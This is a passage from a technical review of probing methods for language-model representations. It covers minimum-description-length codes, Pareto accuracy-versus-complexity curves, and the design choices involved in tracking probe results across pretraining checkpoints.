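In the variational code, Alice does send the weights. The starting point is a code in two parts, where she first sends weights $\theta$ and then the labels. If she and Bob have agreed on a prior $\alpha$ (a probability distribution over weights, fixed before anyone sees the labels) and on a precision $\epsilon$ for each of the $m$ weights, the cost is

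$$-\log_2\left(\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon^m\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Finer precision makes the first part longer. Most weights don't need it, because the probe would predict just as well if they were a little different. The variational code takes advantage of this by replacing each weight with a distribution, usually a bell curve with its own mean and spread. If $\beta$ is the joint distribution over all the weights, the codelength becomes

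$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[L_{p_\theta}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$$

where $L_{p_\theta}$ is what the labels cost under a probe with weights $\theta$. The first term is the data cost, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\beta$ from the prior, and it is the probe cost.

The bits-back argument justifies this codelength for the weights. Suppose Alice also has an encrypted file to send to Bob. She uses some of the file's bits as her source of randomness for drawing one set of weights from $\beta$. She sends those weights, which takes $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\epsilon^m)$ bits, and then the labels. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he has everything Alice had when she trained the probe, so he can run the same training, arrive at the same $\beta$, and work out which bits led her to those weights. Alice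 has therefore also delivered $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\epsilon^m)$ bits of the file, which she can deduct. The precision cancels, leaving $\log_2(\beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta))$, whose average is the KL term.

For example, suppose the prior on a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the probe requires a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01, encoding that weight takes 6.6 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior carries no information from the labels and takes 0 bits.

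The researcher replaces the probe's layers with ones that store a mean and a spread for each weight, and trains them with $L^{\text{var}}$ as the loss. The final value of the loss, summed over the dataset, is the codelength. Any $\beta$ gives a valid code, so poor training can only make the codelength too long.

Voita and Titov use layers that Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) designed in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* to shrink networks for practical use. The sparsity-inducing prior favours weights at or near zero but tolerates a few large ones. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and a random standard deviation $z$, which is shared by all weights attached to the same unit of the network. If a unit doesn't shorten the code for the labels by more than the bits needed to encode its weights, the noise in its $z$ becomes large relative to the mean during training, and the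 researcher can delete the whole unit. The number of units that remain is a second measure of probe complexity.

The log-uniform prior, one of two that Louizos and colleagues propose for $z$, is proportional to $1/|z|$, so it has infinite total mass and isn't a probability distribution. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, show that the posterior over the weights generally isn't a valid distribution either, and they call the description-length reading of such methods "technically flawed". *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) shows that the KL term therefore consists of an infinite constant and a finite part that can still be calculated. The approximation that Louizos and colleagues use assigns a value of zero to a unit that is pure noise, so the zero point is in effect a choice. The constant cancels when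 one subtracts the codelengths of two checkpoints probed with the same starting architecture, but it doesn't cancel in compression, which is a ratio.

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) finds that replacing the log-uniform prior with a proper prior that closely approximates it also produces pathological results. The other prior that Louizos and colleagues propose, based on the half-Cauchy distribution, is proper. Voita and Titov name the method they use but don't specify which of its priors they use.

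### Real labels and control labels on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, which BERT was already displacing in 2020. Their results are still the standard argument for the method, though the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In the first experiment, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units predicted Penn Treebank tags, and then the random labels that Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns to word types. Each cell lists the real task first and the control task second.

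| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational codelength (kbits) | Variational compression | Online codelength (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 31.32 / 19.09 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 59.76 / 10.85 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 49.67 / 8.33 | 115 / 717 |

(The compression values are as printed. Recomputing them from the paper's own dataset sizes gives about 2% more.)

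At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on nonsense labels than on real ones, but the nonsense labels take 64% more bits to encode with the variational code. On the real task, layers 1 and 2 differ by 0.2 points of accuracy, but layer 2's variational codelength is about a fifth longer than layer 1's.

Even so, the control labels compress 19-fold at layer 0, because a probe that recognises a word only has to learn its label once. Blier and Ollivier prove that if labels were instead drawn uniformly and afresh for every token, the chance that any code saves more than $\delta + 1$ bits over the uniform code would be at most $2^{-\delta}$. Codelength therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, which lengthens the code only slightly when there is little to memorise.

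Under both codes, most of the extra bits for the control task are attributed to the probe. The variational code also keeps a larger probe for that task. The layer-1 probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Training pruned these to 664, 55 and 35 for real tags, or roughly 40,000 weights, and to 824, 272 and 260 for control labels, or roughly 307,000. A plain linear probe has about 46,000 weights, so for real tags the variational code reduced a needlessly large network to about the size of a linear probe, without anyone setting that size by hand.

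### Trained and untrained layers

The second experiment bears more directly on checkpoints. It measures codelength for the trained ELMo and its partly randomised copy across seven tasks. Three of them are syntactic:

| Task | Vectors | Variational codelength (kbits) | Online codelength (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Embeddings | 483 | 462 |
| | Layer 1, untrained | 273 | 294 |
| | Layer 1, trained | 209 | 192 |
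| Constituent label | Embeddings | 1,181 | 1,149 |
| | Layer 1, untrained | 877 | 1,081 |
| | Layer 1, trained | 603 | 570 |
| Dependency label | Embeddings | 158 | 175 |
| | Layer 1, untrained | 103 | 106 |
| | Layer 1, trained | 80 | 74 |

Voita and Titov take these results as evidence that codelength separates trained from untrained models where accuracy does not. They are right, but it is easy to overestimate the difference between the two measures. On dependency labels, the online codelength is 30% shorter for the trained layer than for the untrained one, while the accuracy gap is less than 4 points. But the error rates are 6.0% and 9.7%, so the trained layer also makes 38% fewer errors. Part of the contrast arises because both accuracies are close to 100%, where even a large proportional drop in errors adds only a few points.

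Codelength also does not remove the benefit of random mixing. For dependency labels, random mixing accounts for about 70% of the improvement over the embeddings in bits under either code, which is close to its share in accuracy. A codelength curve over pretraining therefore needs its value at step 0 as much as an accuracy curve does.

In all seven tasks, the gap between the trained and untrained first layer is wider under the online code than under the variational code. The gap is widest for constituents, where the trained codelength is 53% of the untrained one under the online code and 69% under the variational code. This is probably partly because the codes use different probes. On the untrained layer, the variational probe labelled 81.35% of constituents correctly, and the standard probe only 77.6%. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the second trained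 layer even has a longer variational codelength than its untrained counterpart, 56.8 kbits against 54.3, although its online codelength is shorter and its standard probe is more accurate. Studies that express checkpoints as a percentage of the random model should therefore use the same code throughout.

Pruned sizes differed clearly between real and control labels, but they hardly differ between the two models. For dependency labels, the hidden layers shrank to 38 and 85 units with the trained first layer, and to 40 and 98 with the untrained one.

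### Stability across settings and seeds

When comparing checkpoints, a measure's stability may matter more than the size of any gap it shows, because finding when a change occurred requires telling small differences from noise. Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment with ten probe settings, combining one or two hidden layers with five widths from 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten settings, but codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten.

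On the real task, codelengths varied little across probe settings. Under the variational code, layer 1 took 82 to 85 kbits and layer 2 took 99 to 103. Under the online code, layer 1 took 87 to 96 and layer 2 took 107 to 116. The layers' ranges were well separated under both codes. On the control task, however, layer 2's online codelength ranged from 696 to 1,016 kbits, and the narrowest probes gave the longest codes. The claim that codelength needs no search for settings therefore holds for ranking layers on real tags, but not for every number the method produces.

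The result was similar across five random seeds. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with seed 1 (97.48% against 97.31%), and layer 2 had it with seed 0 (97.48% against 97.38%). The two layers' codelengths differed clearly, and their order was the same with every seed. The seeds affected only the probe, and all five runs used the same pretrained ELMo, so these runs don't measure how much codelength would vary if ELMo were pretrained again.

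### Where the codes fail

Voita and Titov were surprised that the codes agreed, because Blier and Ollivier had reported that the codes disagreed. Blier and Ollivier trained whole networks on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), and measured the codelength of the labels.

| Code | MNIST (kbits) | CIFAR10 (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
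| Online | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The variational code gave much longer codelengths than the online code, even though it is trained to minimise codelength. (The paper prints two different variational values for MNIST.) Blier and Ollivier did not settle on a reason but suggested several, including imperfect training and a family of distributions $\beta$ too simple to match the ideal one. They doubted that the prior was the cause, because Gaussian priors of various widths gave similar results.

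Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method is the cause, which is plausible because none of the priors that Blier and Ollivier describe was sparsity-inducing. But the tasks also differ. A deep network that learns visual features from 50,000 photographs has far more to encode in its weights than a shallow probe trained on vectors that a language model has already computed. In the ELMo control-task experiment, the variational code was slightly shorter than the online code on real tags at every layer. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations separately, so it isn't safe to assume that the codes will agree for a new model or a much larger probe.

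Classical theory is little help in deciding. Under strong assumptions, the codes should converge on

$$L = nH(Y \mid X) + \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n + O(1)$$

for a model with $d$ parameters. As Blier and Ollivier note, deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions. For the Penn Treebank tags, the middle term alone would come to about 460 kbits for a linear probe on ELMo, several times the entire codelength that Voita and Titov measured with a far larger probe.

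The online code has its own weakness, which Blier and Ollivier call the catch-up phenomenon. A large probe trained on a handful of labels can give the correct next labels such low probability that they take more bits than under the uniform code, and those extra bits stay in the total even after the probe improves. One of their CIFAR10 networks beat the uniform code on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its running total didn't until 5,000. The remedy is to record the loss after each pass of training, encode the next block with whichever stopping point did best, and tell Bob which one it was. Identifying one of at most ten passes adds less than 4 bits per block. This cut the CIFAR10 codelength from 45.3 to 34.9 kbits, so codelengths for two checkpoints probed with different stopping rules are not comparable.

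Voita and Titov's standard probes stop training when the loss on a separate development set stops falling. Bob would need that set's labels to reproduce the training, but the codelength doesn't include them. In the part-of-speech experiment, the development set has 40,117 labels, while the first probe of the online code trains on 950. The online codelengths are therefore somewhat too short as literal message lengths, though comparisons that use the same development set throughout should be less affected.

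The online code is easier to use because it trains an ordinary probe with its ordinary procedure on growing subsets of the data. The variational code needs special layers, a different loss and long training. Voita and Titov ran 200 passes over the data to give the pruning time to work. In return, the variational code gives an explicit codelength for the probe itself and a pruned architecture to inspect. With several layers to probe at each of dozens of checkpoints, most researchers will want a reason to do the extra work.

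Two studies from 2025 still use MDL probes, both with the online code. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) looked for phonological features, such as whether a consonant is voiced, in small transformers that inflect words in seven languages. When they shuffled the labels as a control, compression was below 1.0 in every case. Random labels can be encoded more compactly than with the uniform code only by luck, and overconfident early probes make the codelength longer.

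Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a person's gender could be extracted from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, with an untrained copy of each as the baseline. Every model had a layer, usually close to the last, where the untrained copy gave clearly higher compression than the trained one. Pretraining can evidently make a label either easier or harder to extract at a given layer. They print the formula for compression inverted, as codelength divided by uniform codelength, but interpret higher values as more gender information. Blier and Ollivier's "compression ratio" is also inverted, but they interpret lower values as better.

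## Plotting probe accuracy against probe complexity

Codelength combines the bits needed to encode the labels and the bits needed to encode the probe into one number. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues instead train many probes of different complexity on the same vectors and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity.

### Why neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough

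A researcher who cares only about accuracy will pick the largest probe that trains well, and looking for that probe is ordinary research on building better taggers. The accuracy it reaches depends on how well the labels can be predicted from the sentence, and every contextual model's vectors already contain that information.

Choosing the simplest probe also leads to absurd results, such as one-hot vectors beating BERT's. A one-hot vector has one entry per word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else, so it contains nothing about context. But a very simple probe can't extract much beyond the word's identity from BERT's vectors either, and the word alone is usually enough to predict its part-of-speech tag. Pimentel and colleagues built a lookup table that gives each known word its most common tag, and it tagged 86% of English words and 83% of Turkish words correctly.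 A similar table for pairs of words got 68% and 58% of dependency labels right.

### The frontier and its area

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the comparison matches it on both accuracy and simplicity and beats it on at least one. These probes form the Pareto frontier, which gives the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. The area under the frontier is the Pareto hypervolume. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) illustrates it as the area that boxes cover together when each is drawn from a Pareto-optimal point to a fixed worst-case corner, which here is zero accuracy at maximum complexity.

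Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1. At checkpoint A, probes reach an accuracy of 0.6 at complexity 0.2 and 0.9 at complexity 0.6. At checkpoint B, they reach 0.8 at 0.2 and 0.9 at 0.4. (The example ignores the trivial probe that always guesses the most common label.)

| Checkpoint | Best accuracy, complexity 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

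The best accuracy is 0.9 at both checkpoints, so a plot of best accuracy over pretraining would be flat. The area under the curve of accuracy against complexity grows because simpler probes at the later checkpoint reach accuracies that only complex probes reached before.

The area is only finite if complexity has an upper limit, and the choice of limit affects the result. If the scale in the example ran to 2 instead of 1, with no further gain in accuracy, the areas divided by the maximum complexity would be 0.75 and 0.80, and the difference between the checkpoints would shrink from 0.10 to 0.05. Very different curves can also have the same area. A checkpoint where every probe from complexity 0.2 upwards scores 0.75 has an area of 0.60, the same as A, although its best probe is much worse. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise against reporting hypervolumes without the curves.

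### Rank, nuclear norm and memorisation

The matrix $W$ of a linear probe has one row per label, and its rank is the number of independent directions the probe reads in the vector space. A probe of rank 1 reduces each vector to a single number and computes every label score from that number. To keep the rank at or below $r$, one writes $W$ as a product of two smaller matrices. One reduces the vector to $r$ numbers, and the other turns those into scores. The rank can't exceed the number of labels, so it needs no artificial limit.

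In 2019, Hewitt and Manning had already varied the rank of a probe that reconstructs distances in a syntax tree. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), the probe's performance on BERT stopped rising once the rank approached 64. Pimentel and colleagues adopted the idea but objected that the experiment had no one-hot baseline.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of its independent directions. Rank counts the singular values that aren't zero, while the nuclear norm adds up their sizes, so a direction that the probe barely uses adds little. The probe trains on its usual loss plus a penalty:

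$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda\sum_j \sigma_j(W)$$

Raising $\lambda$ gives probes with a smaller norm and usually lower accuracy. The norm has no natural maximum, so Pimentel and colleagues cut it off at 400 for the labelling tasks and 700 for parsing.

The nuclear norm, unlike rank, depends on the length of the vectors, and so does V-information when the probe's weights are limited. A model whose vectors grow during pretraining would therefore seem to become easier to probe, even if nothing else about them changed. Rescaling the vectors to the same average length at every checkpoint avoids this.

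Neither measure applies directly to a probe with hidden layers, so its complexity is measured by how well it can memorise. The researcher shuffles the labels among the tokens, trains the same architecture on them, and records its accuracy on that training set, which lies between 0 and 1. A second version also shuffles the words, so that the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to help it memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead assigns labels by word type and tests on unseen text.

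Memorisation depends on the vectors as well as the probe. fastText gives every occurrence of "walk" the same vector, so even a huge tagging probe has to give them all the same label and can't memorise labels shuffled token by token. BERT's vectors differ between occurrences, so a probe can memorise the shuffled labels. The same probe architecture can therefore have a different complexity on early and late checkpoints, and part of any change in the curve may come from that difference.

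Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes for each combination of language, vectors and task, half with the nuclear-norm penalty and half with limited rank. For the memorisation measures they trained 50 MLPs per combination, with zero to five layers and 32 to 1,024 hidden units.

### Where word vectors beat BERT

The experiments covered Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For part-of-speech labelling, the hypervolumes of the linear probes were as follows.

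| Language | BERT, nuclear norm | fastText, nuclear norm | One-hot, nuclear norm | BERT, rank | fastText, rank | One-hot, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

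When probe complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, either fastText or one-hot vectors give higher accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. However, only fastText has a larger area under its curve than BERT. One-hot vectors are more accurate than BERT with the simplest probes but less accurate with more complex ones, so their area is smaller than BERT's in all five languages. In English, one-hot vectors are the most accurate with the simplest probes, and ALBERT's vectors are the most accurate with the most complex ones.

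This result is less certain than it appears. The "one-hot" vectors were trained along with the probe, while all the others stayed fixed, and the penalty applies only to $W$. Training could therefore change the word vectors instead of $W$, for instance by lengthening them, without raising the norm. When rank is the measure of complexity, BERT overtakes fastText in Basque and Finnish, and fastText's lead in Turkish shrinks to 0.01. We would expect this if some of fastText's advantage came from the length of its vectors, but the published figures can't confirm it.

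### The case for parsing

Pimentel and colleagues found hardly any trade-off between accuracy and complexity on part-of-speech and dependency labelling, since MLPs with little capacity to memorise scored about as well as those with a lot. They attribute this to the tasks and propose full dependency parsing, where the probe has to pick each word's head from all the words in the sentence.

Their parser passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for its role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent. A matrix $W$ then scores each pair:

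$$p(\text{head of } j = i) = \frac{\exp(h_{i,\text{head}}\, W\, h_{j,\text{tail}})}{\sum_{i'}\exp(h_{i',\text{head}}\, W\, h_{j,\text{tail}})}$$

The probe is based on a well-known parser with its LSTM removed, so any information about context has to come from the vectors. Accuracy is the share of words given the right head. For the memorisation measure, the heads were shuffled within each sentence.

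In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. These figures use memorisation as the complexity measure, so they aren't comparable with the table above. Under the same measure throughout, BERT's lead over fastText was:

| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
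| Dependency label | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Parsing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The lead grows from each task to the next in every language except Marathi, where fastText is slightly ahead even on parsing. The baseline that gives each word type a fixed random vector deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. It scored 0.39 on English parsing, almost as high as fastText. These vectors contain only the word's identity, so 0.39 is a better estimate of how much identity alone contributes than the one-hot score. The one-hot score is probably lower because trainable vectors make memorising easier, which counts as extra complexity.

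For checkpoints, the more useful baseline is an untrained model. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, compared BERT with a copy that kept its word embeddings but had random weights above them. With an MLP probe, part-of-speech accuracy was 90.3% for the trained model and 86.5% for the randomised one. For parsing, where a word counts only if its head and relation are both right, the scores were 76.7% and 54.1%. Pretraining therefore adds about 4 points on tagging and 23 on parsing, so it is much easier to see when the change happens with parsing.

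Cao and colleagues also tried a probe that switches off parts of BERT instead of adding an MLP. They report high accuracy on both tasks with a 72-bit probe, which has one on/off switch for each of 72 weight matrices. But the 72 bits don't include the trained output layer, which would take far more than 72 bits to transmit.

Parsing scores can also be misleading. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on sentences with their words in random order. Following the Pareto approach, they used linear and non-linear probes and included dependency parsing as a task. The models trained on scrambled text did surprisingly well on syntactic probes, sometimes almost as well as the normal model, although tests without a trained probe showed that their syntax was worse. A parsing probe can evidently score well by relying largely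 on which words tend to occur together, so a high score at an early checkpoint doesn't show that the model has learned much from word order.

### Priors and other choices

Pimentel and colleagues object to codelength because it depends on a chosen prior. A researcher can favour one probe over another by changing the prior in the variational code. They therefore add memorisation, which needs no prior. The objection is weaker against the online code, which has no explicit prior and which they accept as a way of comparing probes of different kinds. Its codelength still depends on the probe's architecture and training procedure.

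Hypervolume is open to the same criticism. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) point out that hypervolume depends on the complexity measure, as the reversals in Basque and Finnish show. They instead use Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe assigns to the correct labels when averaged over all the weights its prior allows. For each set of vectors, they choose the architecture and prior with the highest evidence, so the data determine how complex the probe should be. Evidence is closely related to codelength, since its negative logarithm is a codelength for the labels.

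With this method, Immer and colleagues still found that fastText did better than BERT on predicting tense and on every word-level task in Turkish. BERT did better on dependency labels in all six languages they tested. So fastText's success on word-level tasks can't be only a side effect of the nuclear norm, and the argument for using harder tasks doesn't depend on that norm.

Another way to avoid choosing a complexity measure is to base the probe's design on the model's architecture. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a probe should have the same form as the part of the model that would use the information. They trained a probe shaped like one of BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, to predict whole syntax trees. English trees contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information per sentence,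 and the probe recovered up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT but far fewer from an untrained model. This method needs only one kind of probe per checkpoint, but it can't show whether the accuracy gap between simpler and more complex probes narrows during pretraining.

### Drawing the curves across checkpoints

Several non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no study that draws these curves over pretraining. The closest design is in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks accuracy and the amount of noise a probe tolerates across 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. On one dataset, accuracy levelled off by about step 5,000. Noise tolerance had risen from 0.10 to 5.11 by then, and fell to 2.46 by step 30,000. The test was designed for moral content rather than syntax, and noise tolerance isn't complexity, but the result shows that a second measure can reveal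 changes after accuracy has levelled off.

For syntax, the procedure would be:

1. Save the vectors of an annotated corpus at each checkpoint, including step 0.
2. Draw 50 probe settings once and use the same 50 at every checkpoint.
3. Train each probe on the real labels and again on shuffled ones, with the same shuffle throughout.
4. Find the frontier on development data and measure its accuracy on test data. Picking the best of 50 noisy scores would otherwise inflate the curve.
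5. Compute the area with the same limits at every checkpoint, and report it with the curves.
6. Repeat with other random seeds to see how much the area varies by chance.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) plots the accuracy of failure warnings against how early they come, and it fixes its worst-case corner for the same reason as step 5. Probe-Ably, the framework used in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (2022), can do part of the work. It trains 50 probes of varying complexity for each comparison.

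The main drawback is the compute required. Training twice at each of fifty settings takes 100 runs for each checkpoint, layer and task, while the online code takes about as much compute as one run. Thirty checkpoints would require 3,000 runs for a single layer and 36,000 for all twelve layers of BERT. Measuring complexity by rank takes far fewer runs for labelling tasks. With 17 part-of-speech tags there are 17 possible ranks, so 510 linear probes would cover every rank at all thirty checkpoints, not counting repeats.

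*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, recommends simple probes, random baselines and MDL for dealing with probe complexity. For most checkpoint studies, this takes less compute than plotting full curves of accuracy against complexity. The full curves are worth plotting at a few checkpoints where codelength is still falling but accuracy is flat, because they can show whether the simplest probes are still improving or only the more complex ones.

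## Setting up the measurement across checkpoints

All of these measures were designed for a single finished model. To follow a model through pretraining, a researcher must also decide which checkpoints to probe, what to hold constant between them, how much labelled data to use, what scale to plot the results on, and how to identify from the curve when a change happens. Some of these choices can shift the estimated saturation point even if the vectors are the same.

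### Choosing checkpoints

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT models with different random seeds, five of them with intermediate checkpoints. Their schedule is very different from Pythia's:

| Suite | Runs with checkpoints | Saved steps after step 0 | Checkpoints from step 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 5 | Every 20,000 to 200,000, then every 100,000 to 2 million | 0 |
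| Pythia | 10 at each of five sizes | 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | 10 |

The last column matters most because probe scores rise fastest in that range in both suites. The first trained MultiBERTs checkpoint comes after the rise, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had to train earlier ones themselves. Even saving a checkpoint every thousand steps from the start can be too coarse. When Gjinika, Arici and colleagues probed the last layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia for errors in coordinate structures, in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, accuracy was already 95.25% at step 512.

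OLMo, another family of open models, also has early checkpoints, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* tracked 37 of them. The number of checkpoints before the first plateau is worth checking in any suite.

Logarithmic spacing places more checkpoints early in training, when most of the changes happen. Suppose 20 checkpoints are probed between step 1,000 and step 2 million. If they are evenly spaced, they are about 105,000 steps apart, and the second comes long after the rise. If each step number is instead 1.49 times the one before, six checkpoints fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and any event can be dated to within a factor of 1.49. However, the gaps become wide late in training, when a measure may still drop. Pythia's schedule, which is logarithmic at first and evenly spaced afterwards, covers both early and late training.

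Steps are also a poor unit for comparing suites. A Pythia step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, at least 16 times as much text as a MultiBERTs step, which processes 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues observe that the phases of learning occur at the same time in both suites, which is true when time is measured in steps. Measured in tokens, the phases come at least 16 times later in Pythia.

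### Holding everything else constant

The annotated sentences and their order should be the same at every checkpoint. In the online code, the order determines which labels the first probes learn from, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *On the data requirements of probing* that the result depends on it. They also saw the catch-up phenomenon, especially when the classes in the early blocks were unbalanced. It is best to shuffle the sentences once, save the order, and reuse it. Repeating the series with a few other orders shows how much the codelength varies by chance.

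The block schedule should suit the size of the dataset. Gjinika and colleagues used the online code with Voita and Titov's schedule, which starts with 0.1% of the data. Their datasets had only 2,000 or 4,000 sentences, with one label each, so the first probe, a network with two hidden layers, was trained on at most four sentences. With a small dataset, it makes more sense to set the first block as a number of labels rather than a percentage, and to make it large enough to include all the common classes.

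The amount of data must also stay the same, because compression depends on it. Suppose encoding a probe takes 300 bits and encoding each two-class label takes another 0.1 bits. Compression is then 2,000/500 = 4.0 with 2,000 labels and 4,000/700 = 5.7 with 4,000, although the vectors are equally good. Gjinika and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains the lower compression on the one task for which they had only 2,000 sentences.

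The probe's architecture, optimiser, stopping rule and random seed should also stay the same. Gjinika and colleagues start the probe for every block from identical weights. The learning rate is harder to choose, because a rate tuned on the final checkpoint may suit the early ones badly and so exaggerate the improvement. One solution is to tune at every checkpoint and count the choice in the codelength. Zhu and colleagues, for example, search over five learning rates and four batch sizes. Telling Bob which of the 20 combinations to use takes only 4.3 bits.

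The choice of layer affects codelength more than accuracy. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia, accuracy on coordinate structures was close to 97.55% at every layer, but compression ranged from 2.1 to 10. A curve for one layer may therefore not represent the whole model. Probing every layer is safer but takes a lot of computation. With 30 checkpoints, 12 layers, real and control labels, and five pretraining seeds, it means computing 3,600 codelengths.

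Müller-Eberstein and colleagues and van der Wal and colleagues instead give the probe a weighted average of all the layers,

$$h = \sum_l \alpha_l h_l$$

and learn the weights $\alpha_l$ together with the probe. In the same example this takes 300 codelengths. The mixture can hide movement, though. If a distinction becomes easier to extract from layer 6 and harder to extract from layer 9, the weights shift and the codelength may not change. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also report the centre of gravity $\sum_l l\,\alpha_l$, the average depth the probe reads from. Their codelength leaves out the cost of the mixing weights, but this hardly matters. BERT has 13 of them, counting the embeddings, and sending each as a 32-bit number would take 416 bits, against tens of thousands for a typical tagging task.

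### How much labelled data

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to choose the size of a probing dataset. The researcher runs a small pilot on the two sets of vectors, notes the scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, and looks for a training set large enough that neither score should be off by more than half the gap between them. They use a textbook bound on the error of a classifier chosen from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$, which for accuracy gives

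$$n = \frac{8\,\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{(R_1-R_2)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a larger error. With their settings for 768-dimensional vectors, this comes to about 384 divided by the squared gap. A gap of 13 points requires roughly 23,000 training examples, and a gap of half a point requires 15 million, far more than any treebank contains.

These numbers have less theoretical support than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues take the number of possible probes to be $2^{32} \times 769$, for 769 weights of 32 bits each. But the weights vary independently, so the number should be $(2^{32})^{769}$, and the formula then requires about 350 times as much data. The recommendations are also unstable. In a comparison of BERT with GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context, the recommended size ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million examples depending on the pilot sample.

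The power analysis in the same paper is more useful. Power is the probability that a statistical test detects a real difference, and the usual target is 0.8. Zhu and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly drawing a portion of the test set, applying McNemar's test, and counting the share of draws with a significant result. McNemar's test compares how many examples only the first probe gets right with how many only the second does. Distinguishing BERT from GloVe on verb tense took 4,096 test sentences, and 1,024 were not enough. Distinguishing BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text took 256.

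The researcher should first decide the smallest difference between checkpoints that would matter, and then run this analysis on two checkpoints about that far apart. Neighbouring checkpoints on a plateau are a bad choice because there may be no difference to find. Some treebanks are too small. The Marathi treebank that Zhu and colleagues list has 448 test words, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.4 points, even if the words are treated as independent.

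The online code assigns each label a length in bits, so one can compare two checkpoints label by label and resample whole sentences to see how stable the difference is. McNemar's test doesn't apply to codelength because it requires answers that are either right or wrong. The early blocks will contribute much of the noise. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the online code grows with the ratio of the dataset's size to the first block's size, which is 1,000 under Voita and Titov's schedule.

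### How the scale changes the curve

A codelength in bits means little without a comparison. Compression compares it with the uniform code, and the codelength ratio compares it with the randomly initialised model. Min-max scaling sets the starting value to 0 and the best value to 1. Suppose the uniform code takes 400 bits, and an untrained checkpoint and the two after it have codelengths of 100, 50 and 40 bits.

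| Scale | First | Second | Third | Share of the change in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength (bits) | 100 | 50 | 40 | 17% |
| Codelength ratio | 100% | 50% | 40% | 17% |
| Min-max | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 17% |
| Compression | 4 | 8 | 10 | 33% |

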